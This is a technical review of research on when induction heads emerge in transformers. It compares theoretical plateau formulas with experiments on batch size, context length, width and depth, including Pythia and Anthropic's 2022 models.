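Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found that a simpler strategy can delay the formation of induction heads. They generated each training sequence from a different Markov chain, a random process in which the next token depends only on the current one. Most of their chains had two or three tokens. To predict well, a model has to look at what followed earlier copies of the current token in the same sequence, which is a statistical form of induction.

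In one study, two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains went through three stages. They first gave every token the same probability, then predicted from how often each token had appeared in the sequence, and after a long plateau switched quickly to using pairs of tokens. One-layer models never made the switch. When trained on chains in which single-token frequencies carried no information, two-layer transformers learned the pair statistics much faster and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

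The two findings are compatible if the effect of an easy strategy depends on which part of the circuit it trains. In Reddy's task, guessing among the visible labels trains a classifier that the induction head will depend on. In the Markov task, counting single tokens pushes the first layer toward attending to the current token, but induction requires it to attend to the previous one. Natural text probably contains easy patterns of both kinds, so it is hard to predict whether they delay induction heads overall.

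Edelman and colleagues also calculated the first steps of training in a simplified model without softmax (the function that turns attention scores into shares adding up to one). They proved that, for two-token chains and a uniform start, the first gradient step already pushes the second layer towards matching identical tokens, but wrongly pushes the first layer towards attending to the current position. The first layer comes to attend most to the previous token only after the second step, because it gets little useful gradient until the second layer has begun to work. They also proved that two steps are enough to reach the right solution if the second uses specially chosen, highly informative sequences.

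These results don't give a formula for the length of the plateau, and the simplified model spends little or no time in the single-token stage. But the calculation predicts that, on its way to the solution, the first layer should temporarily favour attending any odd number of tokens back, although only attending one token back is useful. The researchers also found this pattern in their real transformers shortly before the switch.

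### What the theorems cover

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, derive a formula for the plateau. Their tokens are random numbers, and the training target has two components, a fixed rule and an induction rule. The fixed rule outputs the number two places before the last. They call it a 4-gram rule because it predicts a fourth token from the three before it. The induction rule averages earlier numbers, giving more weight to those whose predecessors match the current number. A constant α* sets the weight of the fixed rule relative to the induction rule.

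The network has two attention layers but only six trainable numbers, all starting at a small value σ. Wang and colleagues first train the first layer alone until it has become a perfect previous-token head, and only then train the second layer. They prove that the second layer learns almost all of the fixed rule quickly, while at least 99% of the loss from the induction rule remains. For small σ and long sequences, the time until that remaining loss begins to fall is proportional to

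(1 + α*)² × C × ln(1/σ) / w*²,

where C is the context length and w* sets how strongly the target favours matching tokens.

The logarithm comes from the same mechanism as in the two-weight model. The strength of matching is the product of a query weight and a key weight, each of which speeds up the other's growth, and the researchers prove that the two remain equal in size. The part that learns the fixed rule depends directly on its parameter, so it has no such delay. But the previous-token head is already perfect when the second layer starts to learn, so the theorem doesn't cover the hardest case, in which all parts are small at once. The three-weight model suggests that the delay in that case could grow much faster than ln(1/σ).

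Plateau length also depends more steeply on signal strength in this formula than in the simple model. Raising α* from 1 to 3 halves the induction rule's share of the target, from one half to one quarter, but makes the plateau four times as long, because the loss is the squared error and a component half as large contributes a quarter as much to it. The effect of a weaker signal on plateau length therefore depends on how the signal enters the loss.

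Wang and colleagues describe a sudden emergence after the plateau, and their simulation shows one. But the theorem does not settle whether the rise is much shorter than the plateau, because it gives the same expression, up to unknown constants, for the times when the induction loss has fallen by 1% and by 99%. The evidence for a short rise comes from the exponential growth of the weights and from the simulation.

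Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Induction Heads*, prove a result for a more realistic network, with two attention layers, an MLP between them, and the usual loss for predicting tokens. As in the work of Edelman and colleagues, every sequence comes from its own random process, but the next token may depend on several earlier ones. When it depends only on the current one, the result is an ordinary induction head. The proof has three stages, and in each the researchers train one part of the network and freeze the rest:

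- The MLP learns which earlier positions are informative. This takes a time proportional to ln C / (a₀Δ). Here a₀ is the initial strength of matching in the second attention layer, and Δ measures how much more informative the best set of positions is than the next best.
- Heads in the first attention layer each learn to attend to one of those positions, as a previous-token head does. This takes a time proportional to C / (a₀Δ).
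- Matching in the second attention layer grows, quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

The wait for the first attention layer is inversely proportional to a₀, which resembles the three-weight result but has a different cause. Chen and colleagues freeze the second attention layer at its small initial strength, so the gradient that reaches the first layer stays small throughout. The same thing happens in the two-weight model if b is fixed at e. Then a takes a time of about 1/e to reach 1, instead of the ln(1/e) that both weights take when they grow together. The formula may therefore reflect the training schedule more than how induction heads form when everything trains at once.

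Chen and colleagues report that training all parts together converges to a similar solution. They also expect the three stages to arise in the same order without a schedule, because the parts learn at different rates. The proof assumes that each head in the first attention layer starts out favouring a different position, so it doesn't explain how initially similar heads come to specialise.

The order in which the parts develop differs between theoretical analyses. In the calculation by Edelman and colleagues, the second layer is the first to move in a useful direction, while Chen and colleagues complete the first layer before training the second to perform matching. A later gradient-flow analysis, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), reduces the circuit to three parameters and proves that they always emerge in the same order, after a time that grows with the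 square of the context length. Each result depends on the task, the starting weights and how the transformer was simplified.

### A fast rise and a true jump

All of these theories imply that a model makes progress throughout the plateau. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces parts of a model back to the training examples that shaped them, offers some support. The researchers divided training into intervals of 100 updates and found that the examples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training, although the heads appeared suddenly. They then replaced the influential examples in the interval from update 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were forming, with influential examples from earlier or later intervals. These replacements consistently worked better than random examples. The heads also kept developing when the researchers masked 95% of the examples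 in that interval.

A special batch of text is therefore unlikely to have triggered the change. In the two-weight model, each unit of time on the plateau multiplies both weights by about the same factor, so an early batch contributes as much to the eventual rise as a late one. This might explain why influence is spread evenly across the plateau. The model doesn't explain why examples from after the change were just as influential, since by then there should be less left to learn.

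The logistic curve is smooth, however steep it looks on a plot. It differs from a phase transition in the strict sense used in physics, where the best solution switches from one form to another when some quantity crosses a threshold. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, point out that formulas for how long learning takes can't be used to distinguish the two. They therefore asked which attention pattern is most probable given a certain amount of training data, without following the training process.

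Lavie and colleagues applied this approach to one attention layer whose task is to output the previous token, which is the job of a previous-token head. With ordinary softmax attention, the most probable pattern jumped to previous-token attention at about 300 training sequences in their example. They confirmed this jump by sampling from the theoretical distribution and by training networks with Adam. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the layer began attending equally to all tokens after a first transition, and the previous-token pattern then developed gradually.

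Models without a softmax, like the one Edelman and colleagues analysed, may therefore make the change look more gradual than it is in a real transformer. The result also concerns the number of different training sequences, not the number of updates. In large language models that see each text only once, the two increase together, so a delay could reflect a need for more data, more updates or both. Gradient-flow theories assume unlimited data from the start, so they can't represent a shortage.

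### Predictions to test

The theories make the following predictions about real models, though with very different degrees of support:

1. At a constant learning rate, induction heads should form after a fixed value of learning rate × updates. Halving the learning rate would double the number of updates needed, while changing only the batch size would leave that number the same. This follows from the assumption of gradient flow, which the theorems on waiting times share, so it tests the assumption more than any particular theorem. Gradient noise and Adam could both break the rule.

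2. Smaller initial weights should lengthen the wait. Wang and colleagues prove that it grows like ln(1/σ) when the previous-token head is already in place, and Chen and colleagues prove that it grows like 1/a₀ when the rest of the network is frozen. For a circuit whose parts all develop together, the growth rate is an inference from the simple models. Making the initial weights ten times smaller should add about 2.3 units of gradient-flow time if two small parts have to grow together, but should make the wait about ten times as long if there are three.

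3. A weaker signal for induction should lengthen the wait. Saxe and colleagues prove that the time is roughly proportional to 1/s in linear networks, and Wang and colleagues prove an inverse-square relationship for their squared loss. For language models one can only infer that, if copying helps on half as many tokens, the wait should be roughly twice as long. Easier patterns in the text could shorten or lengthen it further.

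4. Width could have an effect in either direction, and none of the theorems described above gives the waiting time as a function of it. Two random vectors overlap less in a wider model, by an amount that shrinks like 1/√width. If the initial strength of each part shrinks in the same way, making a model ten times as wide adds only about 1.2 units of time in the two-weight model, but makes the wait about 3.2 times as long in the three-weight model. Wider models also tend to have more heads, which improves the chance that some of them start in a favourable position. The snapshots of Anthropic's full-scale models from 2022 would probably have missed the smaller shift, and could only just have revealed the larger one.

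5. Extra depth should not delay induction heads much, and might bring them forward. The circuit needs only two attention layers however many the model has, and further layers supply more pairs of heads that could form it. This is an inference, because the proofs about induction heads cover only two-layer models. Saxe and colleagues do show that depth need not slow learning by itself: from certain starting weights, even extremely deep linear networks learn with only a limited delay.

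6. Smaller initial weights should make the change look sharper relative to the wait, because they lengthen the wait but not the rise. A weaker signal should stretch both by about the same factor and leave the shape of the curve almost unchanged. Both statements are exact or nearly so in the two-weight model, but they are inferences for transformers. The experiments of Singh and colleagues already show that the length of the rise can depend on which parts of the circuit still have to develop.

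## Whether the timing follows tokens, updates or batch size

Nearly all the 2022 models had the same batch size and context length, so their shared window could be a fixed number of tokens or a fixed number of updates. To tell these apart, someone has to vary the settings. Suppose the number of updates before induction heads emerge follows

U = K / (B^x × C^y),

where K is a constant and x and y are exponents to be measured. If models need a fixed number of tokens, then U × B × C is constant, so U must be proportional to 1/(BC) and both exponents equal 1. Doubling the batch size would then halve the number of updates. If models need a fixed number of updates, both exponents are 0, and doubling the batch size doubles the number of tokens. With exponents between 0 and 1, larger batches save some updates but cost extra tokens, and neither clock is right.

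### One model at three batch sizes

Evidence that the timing follows updates comes from *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024). Lv and colleagues trained a 12-layer model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens, using sequences of 1,024 tokens. They then trained it twice more from the same initial weights, once with half the batch size and once with double. All three models could copy from their context after about 38,000 updates, although by then the model with the largest batches had seen four times as many tokens as the one with the smallest. A higher learning rate made copying appear earlier. Lv and colleagues concluded that copying depends on the amount of optimisation, which is set by the learning rate and the number of updates and is close to gradient-flow time.

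After the same number of tokens, models with different batch sizes had similar training losses, but those trained with larger batches were worse at copying.

The figure of 38,000 updates may mark where Lv and colleagues compared the models rather than when copying began. They give the batch sizes as 32, 64 and 128, and describe the 64 as the number of sequences on each of eight processors. That makes 512 sequences per update in the main run, and presumably 256 and 1,024 in the others. (They also equate 4,000 updates with about 1.85 billion tokens, or roughly 450 sequences per update, which is much closer to 512 than to 64.) With 1,024 sequences per update, 40 billion tokens last for just over 38,000 updates, so if the largest-batch run used that much text, its training ended there. In the main run, accuracy surged at 15 billion tokens, or about 29,000 updates. Similar accuracy after equal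 numbers of updates is still evidence that the timing does not follow tokens, but it is weaker than if copying had been shown to emerge after the same number of updates in all three runs.

The test was also much harder than the usual ones for induction heads. Each prompt contained 50 strings of random tokens, averaging 18 tokens each, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of the strings. The model had to find that string and produce its last six tokens. Because all six had to be right, the score would stay low while per-token accuracy was moderate, then climb steeply as it improved. A model that got each token right 70% of the time, independently, would produce all six only 12% of the time, compared with 53% for a model that was right 90% of the time.

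By contrast, the model's in-context learning score had settled at about 0.5 nats after roughly 4,000 updates. The first induction heads had probably formed by then, because in other models this score jumps as they form. The later changes look more like refinement, since Lv and colleagues found that induction heads developed first in the shallow layers and then in deeper ones. Their batch-size comparison used only the hard copying test, so it shows that the timing of reliable long-range copying does not follow tokens, but it does not show what determines when induction heads first emerge.

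### A law that fits neither clock

Aoyama and colleagues measured the emergence point itself while varying both batch size and context length. The version of their study published in 2026 draws on 35 models. They trained 29 of these from scratch in the style of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens of web text:

- 15 runs of a two-layer model with 50 million parameters. In one set, the batch size ranged from 4 to 512 with the context length fixed at 1,024. In the other, the context length ranged from 32 to 2,048 with the batch size fixed at 16. (They left out three runs with even shorter contexts, which never formed induction heads.)
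- Seven runs each of models with 125 million and 350 million parameters, also with various settings.

The other six are public Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all trained with a batch size of 1,024 and a context length of 2,048.

The researchers located each model's emergence point by fitting connected lines to its prefix-matching score. They then fitted a straight-line relationship between the logarithms of updates, batch size and context length, which gives

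U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. Multiplying both sides by B × C turns this into a formula for tokens:

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

Doubling the batch size makes induction heads emerge after 23% fewer updates but 55% more tokens. Doubling the context length makes them emerge after 35% fewer updates but 31% more tokens. A term for model size made no significant difference, so the researchers dropped it.

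The fit is inconsistent with induction heads forming after either a fixed number of tokens or a fixed number of updates, since the batch-size and context-length exponents would then both be 0 or both be 1. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.45 for the batch-size exponent and from 0.47 to 0.76 for the context-length exponent. The researchers repeated the fit with three other measures of induction, such as accuracy at completing a repeated random string, and again found exponents between 0 and 1.

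So models can form induction heads over the same window of tokens only if they share a batch size and a context length, as most of the 2022 models did. Matching the number of tokens per update may not be enough. For example, 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens and 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens both come to about a million tokens, but the law predicts that induction heads form after 375 updates in the first case and about 530 in the second.

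### How well the law predicts

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This is weaker evidence for the law than it seems, because both numbers contain the factor B × C, the number of tokens per update. That factor varies by more than a thousandfold across the models, so the two numbers would rise together even if the law predicted the number of updates badly. In the six settings that the researchers repeated with different random starts, B × C alone has a correlation of about 0.98 with the number of tokens at emergence, on a logarithmic scale.

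Their cross-validation is a better test of the law. They fitted it to 28 models, used it to predict the number of updates for the remaining seven, and repeated this until they had predicted every model once. The law explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in the held-out models. The exponents also stayed stable, at 0.35 to 0.40 for batch size and 0.54 to 0.65 for context length. But many of the models, including all six Pythia models, share their settings with others, so the held-out models often had the same settings as models used in the fit. It is less certain how well the law predicts models with new settings.

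The six repeated settings allow a more direct check. The table shows the average emergence point over three random starts, with the two right-hand columns calculated here from the published figures:

| Batch size | Context length | Updates at emergence | Updates according to the law | Tokens at emergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 16,000 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,730 | 6,820 | 28 million |
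| 16 | 1,024 | 3,210 | 2,900 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,870 | 1,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,350 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 810 | 426 million |

The same two-layer model needed 25 times as many updates in one setting as in another, and 20 times as many tokens. The random start had far less effect, with a typical spread between runs of 16% at most. The law is usually close but can be wrong by a factor of about 1.5, as with a batch size of 16 and a context length of 2,048.

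Another group's results are further evidence against a universal number of updates. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), a two-layer language model formed induction heads between 8,500 and 17,000 updates, at least ten times later than in the large-batch runs of Aoyama and colleagues.

### Larger batches eventually stop helping

The table also suggests that the number of updates before induction heads form doesn't follow a single power law in batch size. With a context length of 1,024, raising the batch size from 16 to 128 cut the number of updates by a factor of 3.3, an exponent of 0.58. Raising it again to 512 cut the number by a factor of only 1.2, an exponent of 0.13. The fitted exponent of 0.37 is therefore a kind of average over a changing exponent. At small batch sizes, the timing is about midway between following tokens and following updates,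 and it gets closer to following updates as batches grow.

Aoyama and colleagues noticed that the emergence point changes little beyond a batch size of 128, and they suggest that it becomes constant once the gradient is accurate enough. The gradient from a batch is an average over its sequences, so it contains random noise, which shrinks as the batch grows. Once most of the noise has gone, more sequences hardly improve the update. The final loss of their models is consistent with this explanation. For the same billion tokens, increasing the batch size up to 64 improved the final loss, but larger batches made it worse, presumably because the model made fewer updates without making much better ones.

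The bend is less certain than it looks in the table. After the first 100 million tokens, the researchers saved a snapshot only every 100 million tokens. With a batch size of 128, the snapshots on either side of the emergence point come after about 760 and 1,530 updates. With a batch size of 512, they come after about 760 and 950. The fitted lines estimate where the rise began between snapshots, so the true gap could be larger than the one between 970 and 810 updates, or there could be no gap. Repeating the runs with the same snapshot schedule doesn't solve this problem.

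The learning rate could also have exaggerated the bend. It fell gradually over each run, and a run with a batch size of 512 lasted only about 1,900 updates. Induction heads emerged more than 40% of the way through that run, when the rate was already well below its peak. If progress were proportional to the learning rate and the rate fell to zero by the end, the emergence points for batch sizes of 16, 128 and 512 would correspond to about 2,900, 920 and 700 updates at the full rate. The exponent for the step from 128 to 512 would rise from 0.13 to 0.20, which is still much lower than for the step from 16 to 128.

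Researchers studying training efficiency have looked for the same kind of limit, the "critical batch size", which is roughly the largest batch that doesn't make training substantially less efficient in its use of tokens. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it during the training of OLMo, a family of open language models, and found that it starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. The pattern was similar for models with one billion and seven billion parameters. Since induction heads form early, the large batches used to train large models may well be above the critical size at that point, in which case the number of updates would predict the timing better than the number of tokens. But the study measured how batch size affects the overall loss. Induction initially contributes only a small part of the gradient, so larger batches may be needed before noise stops affecting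 how quickly it is learned.

### Whether the two experiments disagree

The law predicts that the number of updates should fall by a factor of 1.7 between batch sizes of 256 and 1,024, but Lv and colleagues found no clear difference. This is probably because the single power law is too simple, not because the two experiments disagree about the effect of batch size. All three of Lv and colleagues' batch sizes lie in the range where the curve seems to flatten. If the exponent there is 0.13, quadrupling the batch size would reduce the number of updates by only about 16%, which would be easy to miss with their method.

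The surge in Lv and colleagues' copying test came tens of thousands of updates later because the test measured a more demanding skill. For their main run, the law gives an emergence point of about 810 updates. They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 updates, which would delay emergence to about 1,800 if progress is proportional to the rate. That is still well before the in-context learning score settled at around 4,000 updates.

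Lv and colleagues saw no effect of batch size, and the large batches seem a likelier explanation than the difference between the tests. In the experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, accuracy at completing repeated strings depended more on batch size than the prefix-matching score did, with an exponent of 0.59 instead of 0.37. This isn't conclusive, because their copying test was far easier than the one Lv and colleagues used.

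### Applying the law to Pythia and the 2022 models

The law gives these emergence points for two well-known groups of models. Like the other values calculated from the law, they are illustrative and don't appear in the paper.

| Models | Batch size | Context length | Updates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1,024 | 2,048 | 410 | 0.86 billion |
| Anthropic's 2022 models | 128 | 8,192 | 375 | 0.39 billion |

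(These use the exponents to four decimal places. The rounded ones give 0.82 and 0.37 billion tokens.)

The Pythia figure isn't an independent test of the law, because the law is based partly on those models. The estimated timing also depends heavily on how the change is dated. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* placed the change in Pythia at about 2 billion tokens, more than twice as late. That study dated the change to the first snapshot in which the score exceeded a threshold, whereas the law predicts where the rise begins.

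None of Anthropic's models were used to fit the law, so they are a real test of it, and it does poorly. Olsson and colleagues saw the phase change in their small models between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, or roughly 950 to 2,900 updates. The law predicts only when the change starts, so the fair comparison is with the beginning of that window, at 1 billion tokens. Even then, the law's figure is too low by a factor of 2.5, a larger error than in any of the six repeated settings.

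Learning-rate warm-up could account for most of the remaining gap. It lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens in these models, but only 10 million in Aoyama and colleagues' own runs. If the learning rate rose linearly from zero and progress was proportional to the rate, the warm-up would move the predicted emergence from 0.39 to about 1.1 billion tokens, almost exactly where the observed window begins. This agreement may be partly luck, because Adam's steps depend on more than the learning rate and the two groups may have used different peak rates. The law also includes the Pythia models. If they too formed induction heads during a long warm-up, the law already contains some of this delay and the correction counts it twice.

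Context length is another plausible cause. The longest context in the fit was 2,048 tokens, so applying the law to the 2022 models means extrapolating to sequences four times as long. Even within the fitted range, at a batch size of 16, going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens reduced the number of updates by only 11%, where the law predicts 35%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the law may fail for long contexts. If contexts beyond 2,048 tokens did not reduce the number of updates further, the prediction for the 2022 models would be 880 updates, or 0.92 billion tokens. The warm-up correction would raise this to about 1.7 billion tokens.

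Either correction alone brings the prediction close to the observed window, and the two together put it well inside. The mismatch is therefore not strong evidence against the law, but the 2022 models can't confirm it either, because the prediction can be adjusted by so much. Differences in the training text and in the number of possible tokens, which the law also ignores, could shift the timing further.

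### What gradient flow can and cannot predict

Gradient flow predicts that batch size should not affect the number of updates. This is nearly right for large batches but clearly fails for small ones, where the same model needed 3.3 times as many updates at a batch size of 16 as at 128. The result is reasonable because gradient flow leaves out noise, which is lowest in large batches.

The optimiser offers a possible explanation for the behaviour in between. Suppose the part of the gradient that builds the induction circuit has size g, and the noise from a single sequence has size s. Averaging over a batch reduces the noise to s/√B. Because of Adam's rescaling, the circuit then grows at a speed roughly proportional to

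g / √(g² + s²/B).

When noise dominates, this is about g√B/s. The speed of growth is then proportional to √B and the number of updates to 1/√B, giving an exponent of 0.5. When the batch is so large that noise is negligible, the speed no longer depends on B, and the exponent is 0. The measured exponents, 0.58 for small batches and 0.13 for large ones, roughly fit this pattern. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate, the noise would mostly cancel out over many updates, so batch size should matter much less. This explanation is an inference from how Adam works, and neither experiment tested it by changing the optimiser.

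If it is right, no gradient-flow theory could have predicted the batch-size exponent of 0.37, because it depends on the noise, the optimiser and the range of batch sizes in the fit. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the law only to the six settings in the table, the exponent rose to 0.47.

Longer sequences give the model more text per update, but they also change the task, because they contain more repetition and more positions to search. The context-length exponent therefore doesn't test gradient flow in the same way. Gradient flow allows the timing to change when the task does, and whether longer contexts should speed up or delay induction heads depends on the details of the text and the model.

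The prediction that halving the learning rate doubles the number of updates before induction heads form is largely untested. Lv and colleagues found an effect in the predicted direction but didn't report whether it was proportional, and Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate for all the models they trained.

Measuring training in updates rather than tokens changes what needs explaining about the 2022 finding. Gradient flow gives no reason for models of different sizes to form induction heads after the same number of *tokens*. But a theory based on it could try to explain why models that differ a thousandfold in size should need a similar number of *updates* at similar settings.

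## Whether width and depth change the timing

Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, is the best public test of whether model size changes the timing. In *Pythia* (2023), Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. All eight used the same batch size and context length, so neither can mask an effect of size or be mistaken for one.

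### Dates read from saved checkpoints

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used two tasks that depend on induction heads. In one, the model must finish "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it must finish "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest part of the network that kept at least 80% of the model's performance, then added up the induction scores of the heads in it.

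This method could date the heads slightly late, because it ignores heads outside the selected part of the network, and the selection means little while the model still does badly at the task. The spacing of the checkpoints is a bigger limitation. The relevant ones come after 512, 1,000 and 2,000 updates, or 1.07, 2.10 and 4.19 billion tokens, so they are about a factor of two apart, as in Anthropic's full-scale series. One model could form the heads after almost twice as many tokens as another, and the two would still seem to form them at the same time.

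Tigges and colleagues found that, on each task, extra size stopped speeding up learning beyond some point. The models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task with names fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at a speed closer to that of the 160-million-parameter model. This is only a hint that very large models might be slower, because the task also needs other kinds of head, and the researchers did not search the two largest models for heads because that would have taken too much compute.

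The timing varied much more across three models of similar size. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a "mixture-of-experts" model that has seven billion parameters but uses only about one billion for each token. Xu counted an induction head as present once it attended to the right token at least 50 times as much as to an average other token. By this test, induction heads appeared after about 6 billion training tokens in Pythia, about 10 billion in OLMo and at most 20 billion in OLMoE.

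These figures are upper bounds, because each is the first tested checkpoint where some heads pass the test, and those heads could have formed at any point since the previous one. OLMoE's first published checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already has the heads, so they could have formed at any time before it. In Pythia, Xu tested no checkpoints between 1.1 billion and 6.3 billion tokens.

Another measurement in the same paper narrows the gap. To find out how high heads score by chance, Xu also examined Pythia after 1,000 updates, or 2.1 billion tokens, and the best head already gave the right token 125 times the average attention. At 1.1 billion tokens, the head that ended up strongest had reached only 3.9 times. This model therefore probably crossed the threshold between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens, which fits the date from Tigges and colleagues. (Xu's figures on how early the final heads can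 be found put one of Pythia's at 0.5 billion tokens and one of OLMo's at 2 billion. The first is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, but the second suggests that OLMo's date is also too late.)

The three models differ in training text and architecture but use nearly the same number of parameters per token, so they can't show whether size affects the timing. They do show that differences in checkpoints alone can make the apparent dates vary by a factor of three.

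### The size term in the regression

Before dropping model size from their law, Aoyama and colleagues gave it its own exponent, alongside those for batch size and context length. They estimated this exponent at −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125, and repeated the estimate with three other measures of when induction emerges. The last column of the table, calculated for this report as an illustration, applies each interval to their full range of models, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters. That is a 138-fold range, or slightly over two orders of magnitude, although the paper describes it as more than three.

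| Measure of emergence | Exponent for size | 95% interval | Possible change over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix-matching score | −0.003 | −0.130 to 0.125 | 1.9 times earlier to 1.9 times later |
| Head's push towards the right token | −0.007 | −0.137 to 0.123 | 2.0 times earlier to 1.8 times later |
| Accuracy on repeated strings | −0.015 | −0.188 to 0.157 | 2.5 times earlier to 2.2 times later |
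| Average rank of the right token | 0.130 | −0.068 to 0.327 | 1.4 times earlier to 5.0 times later |

The best estimate for the prefix-matching score is a shift of about 1%, but the data are consistent with a nearly twofold change in either direction. The fourth measure gives a larger best estimate, with the largest model improving 1.9 times later than the smallest, though the interval includes no change. This measure is based on the whole model's predictions, so it may reflect more than the formation of the first induction head.

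A single exponent for size also can't separate the effects of width and depth. The models that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves have 2, 12 and 24 layers, but their listed widths are 768 for the smallest and 1,024 for the other two. The actual difference in width may be smaller, because 1,024 doesn't divide evenly among the 12-layer model's 12 heads, so its listed width may be wrong. These runs therefore mainly test depth, and they do so fairly well because they all used the same learning rate. If the exponent is the same at every size, the interval is consistent with the 24-layer model forming induction heads anywhere from 22% earlier to 28% later than the 2-layer model.

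Almost all the variation in width comes from the six Pythia models in the fit, each a single run, with widths from 512 to 4,096. The law gives an emergence time of about 410 updates for induction heads in these models. That falls between the checkpoints at 256 and 512, so here too the checkpoints are a factor of two apart.

### How training can become independent of width

One might expect a wider model to learn at a different speed because every sum inside it has more terms. A hidden layer computes each of its numbers by multiplying each of d inputs by a weight and adding the results. The weights are random at the start of training, so the terms partly cancel and the sum grows only like √d times the typical weight. Developers therefore usually make the initial weights proportional to 1/√d, which keeps the sum about the same size at any width.

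Each update moves the weights in a direction aligned with the inputs, so the changes add up instead of cancelling, and their combined effect grows in proportion to the width d. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. At the same learning rate, a model eight times as wide therefore responds about eight times as strongly to each update. Dividing the learning rate of the hidden layers by the width removes this difference.

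This is the main idea of maximal update parameterisation, or μP, a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates. Developers usually use it to find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), researchers have tested this on transformers of up to 10 billion parameters. For attention, μP also divides the dot product of a query and a key by the dimension of the vectors, whereas ordinary transformers divide by its square root.

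Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, checked whether such models also develop alike during training. They trained GPT-2-style models of different widths on web text under μP, keeping the number of heads fixed. The loss curves coincided early on, but the narrower a model was, the sooner it fell behind the widest. The attention patterns became nearly identical as width increased. In small test networks, the loss curves agreed closely under μP but not under standard scaling.

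Induction heads form early, when the curves for different widths still agree, so under μP they should appear at nearly the same time in all sufficiently wide models. Vyas and colleagues name induction heads as something their result might help explain, but they did not measure when the heads formed. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) gives a reason why a common skill could develop on the same schedule at every width while the overall loss still depends on width. It split a transformer's loss into a part due to 60 leading components and a remainder. The first part was almost the same at every width throughout training and accounted for most of the improvement in loss.

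The two-weight model from earlier can be extended to show how width drops out. Suppose the strength of matching is the average of N products, u = (a₁b₁ + … + a_N b_N)/N, where all the weights start at random with typical size e. Suppose also that the learning rate makes the speed of each weight independent of N, so that aᵢ changes at the rate bᵢ(1 − u) and bᵢ at the rate aᵢ(1 − u). Then

du/dt = (average of a² + average of b²)(1 − u).

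In a wide model the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so u starts close to zero. But the two averages on the right both start at e², however large N is. Early in training u is about e² sinh(2t), and it reaches one half at about t = ln(1/e) + 0.35. For e = 0.01 that is 4.95 whether the vectors have 100 or 10,000 numbers, compared with 4.6 for a single pair of equal weights. This calculation and the ones below that use the same toy model are illustrations and do not come from any paper.

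Random vectors overlap less in a wider model, but this does not have to lengthen the wait before induction heads form. It could if two parts of the circuit both began as chance overlaps, because each would then receive its gradient through the other, and the wait would grow with the logarithm of the width. Real attention reduces this problem because an untrained head spreads its attention over all earlier tokens, so at any width it already passes on a little information about the previous token.

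A model's width is usually the number of heads times the size of each head, so the theory also has to specify whether a wider model has more heads or larger ones. In *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics*, Bordelon, Chaudhry and Pehlevan (2024) worked out both cases for plain gradient descent. If head size grows without limit while the number of heads stays fixed, all heads in a layer end up doing the same thing. If the number of heads grows instead, the heads stay different, but their combined effect settles to a fixed average, and the random starting weights no longer influence how the model's predictions develop. Beyond some number, adding heads would then not change the timing.

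Bordelon and colleagues hold the number of updates fixed as the model grows. Their result can't rule out a plateau that lengthens with width, because even a slowly lengthening one would eventually outlast any fixed number of updates. The solvable models of induction heads don't supply the missing formula either.

### The learning rates of the Pythia models

Biderman and colleagues lowered the learning rate as their models grew, by about the amount μP recommends for hidden layers, though they do not describe their models as using μP. They largely followed the settings of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. The last column of this table was calculated for this report.

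| Model | Width | Layers | Heads per layer | Learning rate | Learning rate × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 512 | 6 | 8 | 0.00100 | 0.51 |
| 160 million | 768 | 12 | 12 | 0.00060 | 0.46 |
| 410 million | 1,024 | 24 | 16 | 0.00030 | 0.31 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 16 | 8 | 0.00030 | 0.61 |
| 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 24 | 16 | 0.00020 | 0.41 |
| 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 32 | 32 | 0.00016 | 0.41 |
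| 6.9 billion | 4,096 | 32 | 32 | 0.00012 | 0.49 |
| 12 billion | 5,120 | 36 | 40 | 0.00012 | 0.61 |

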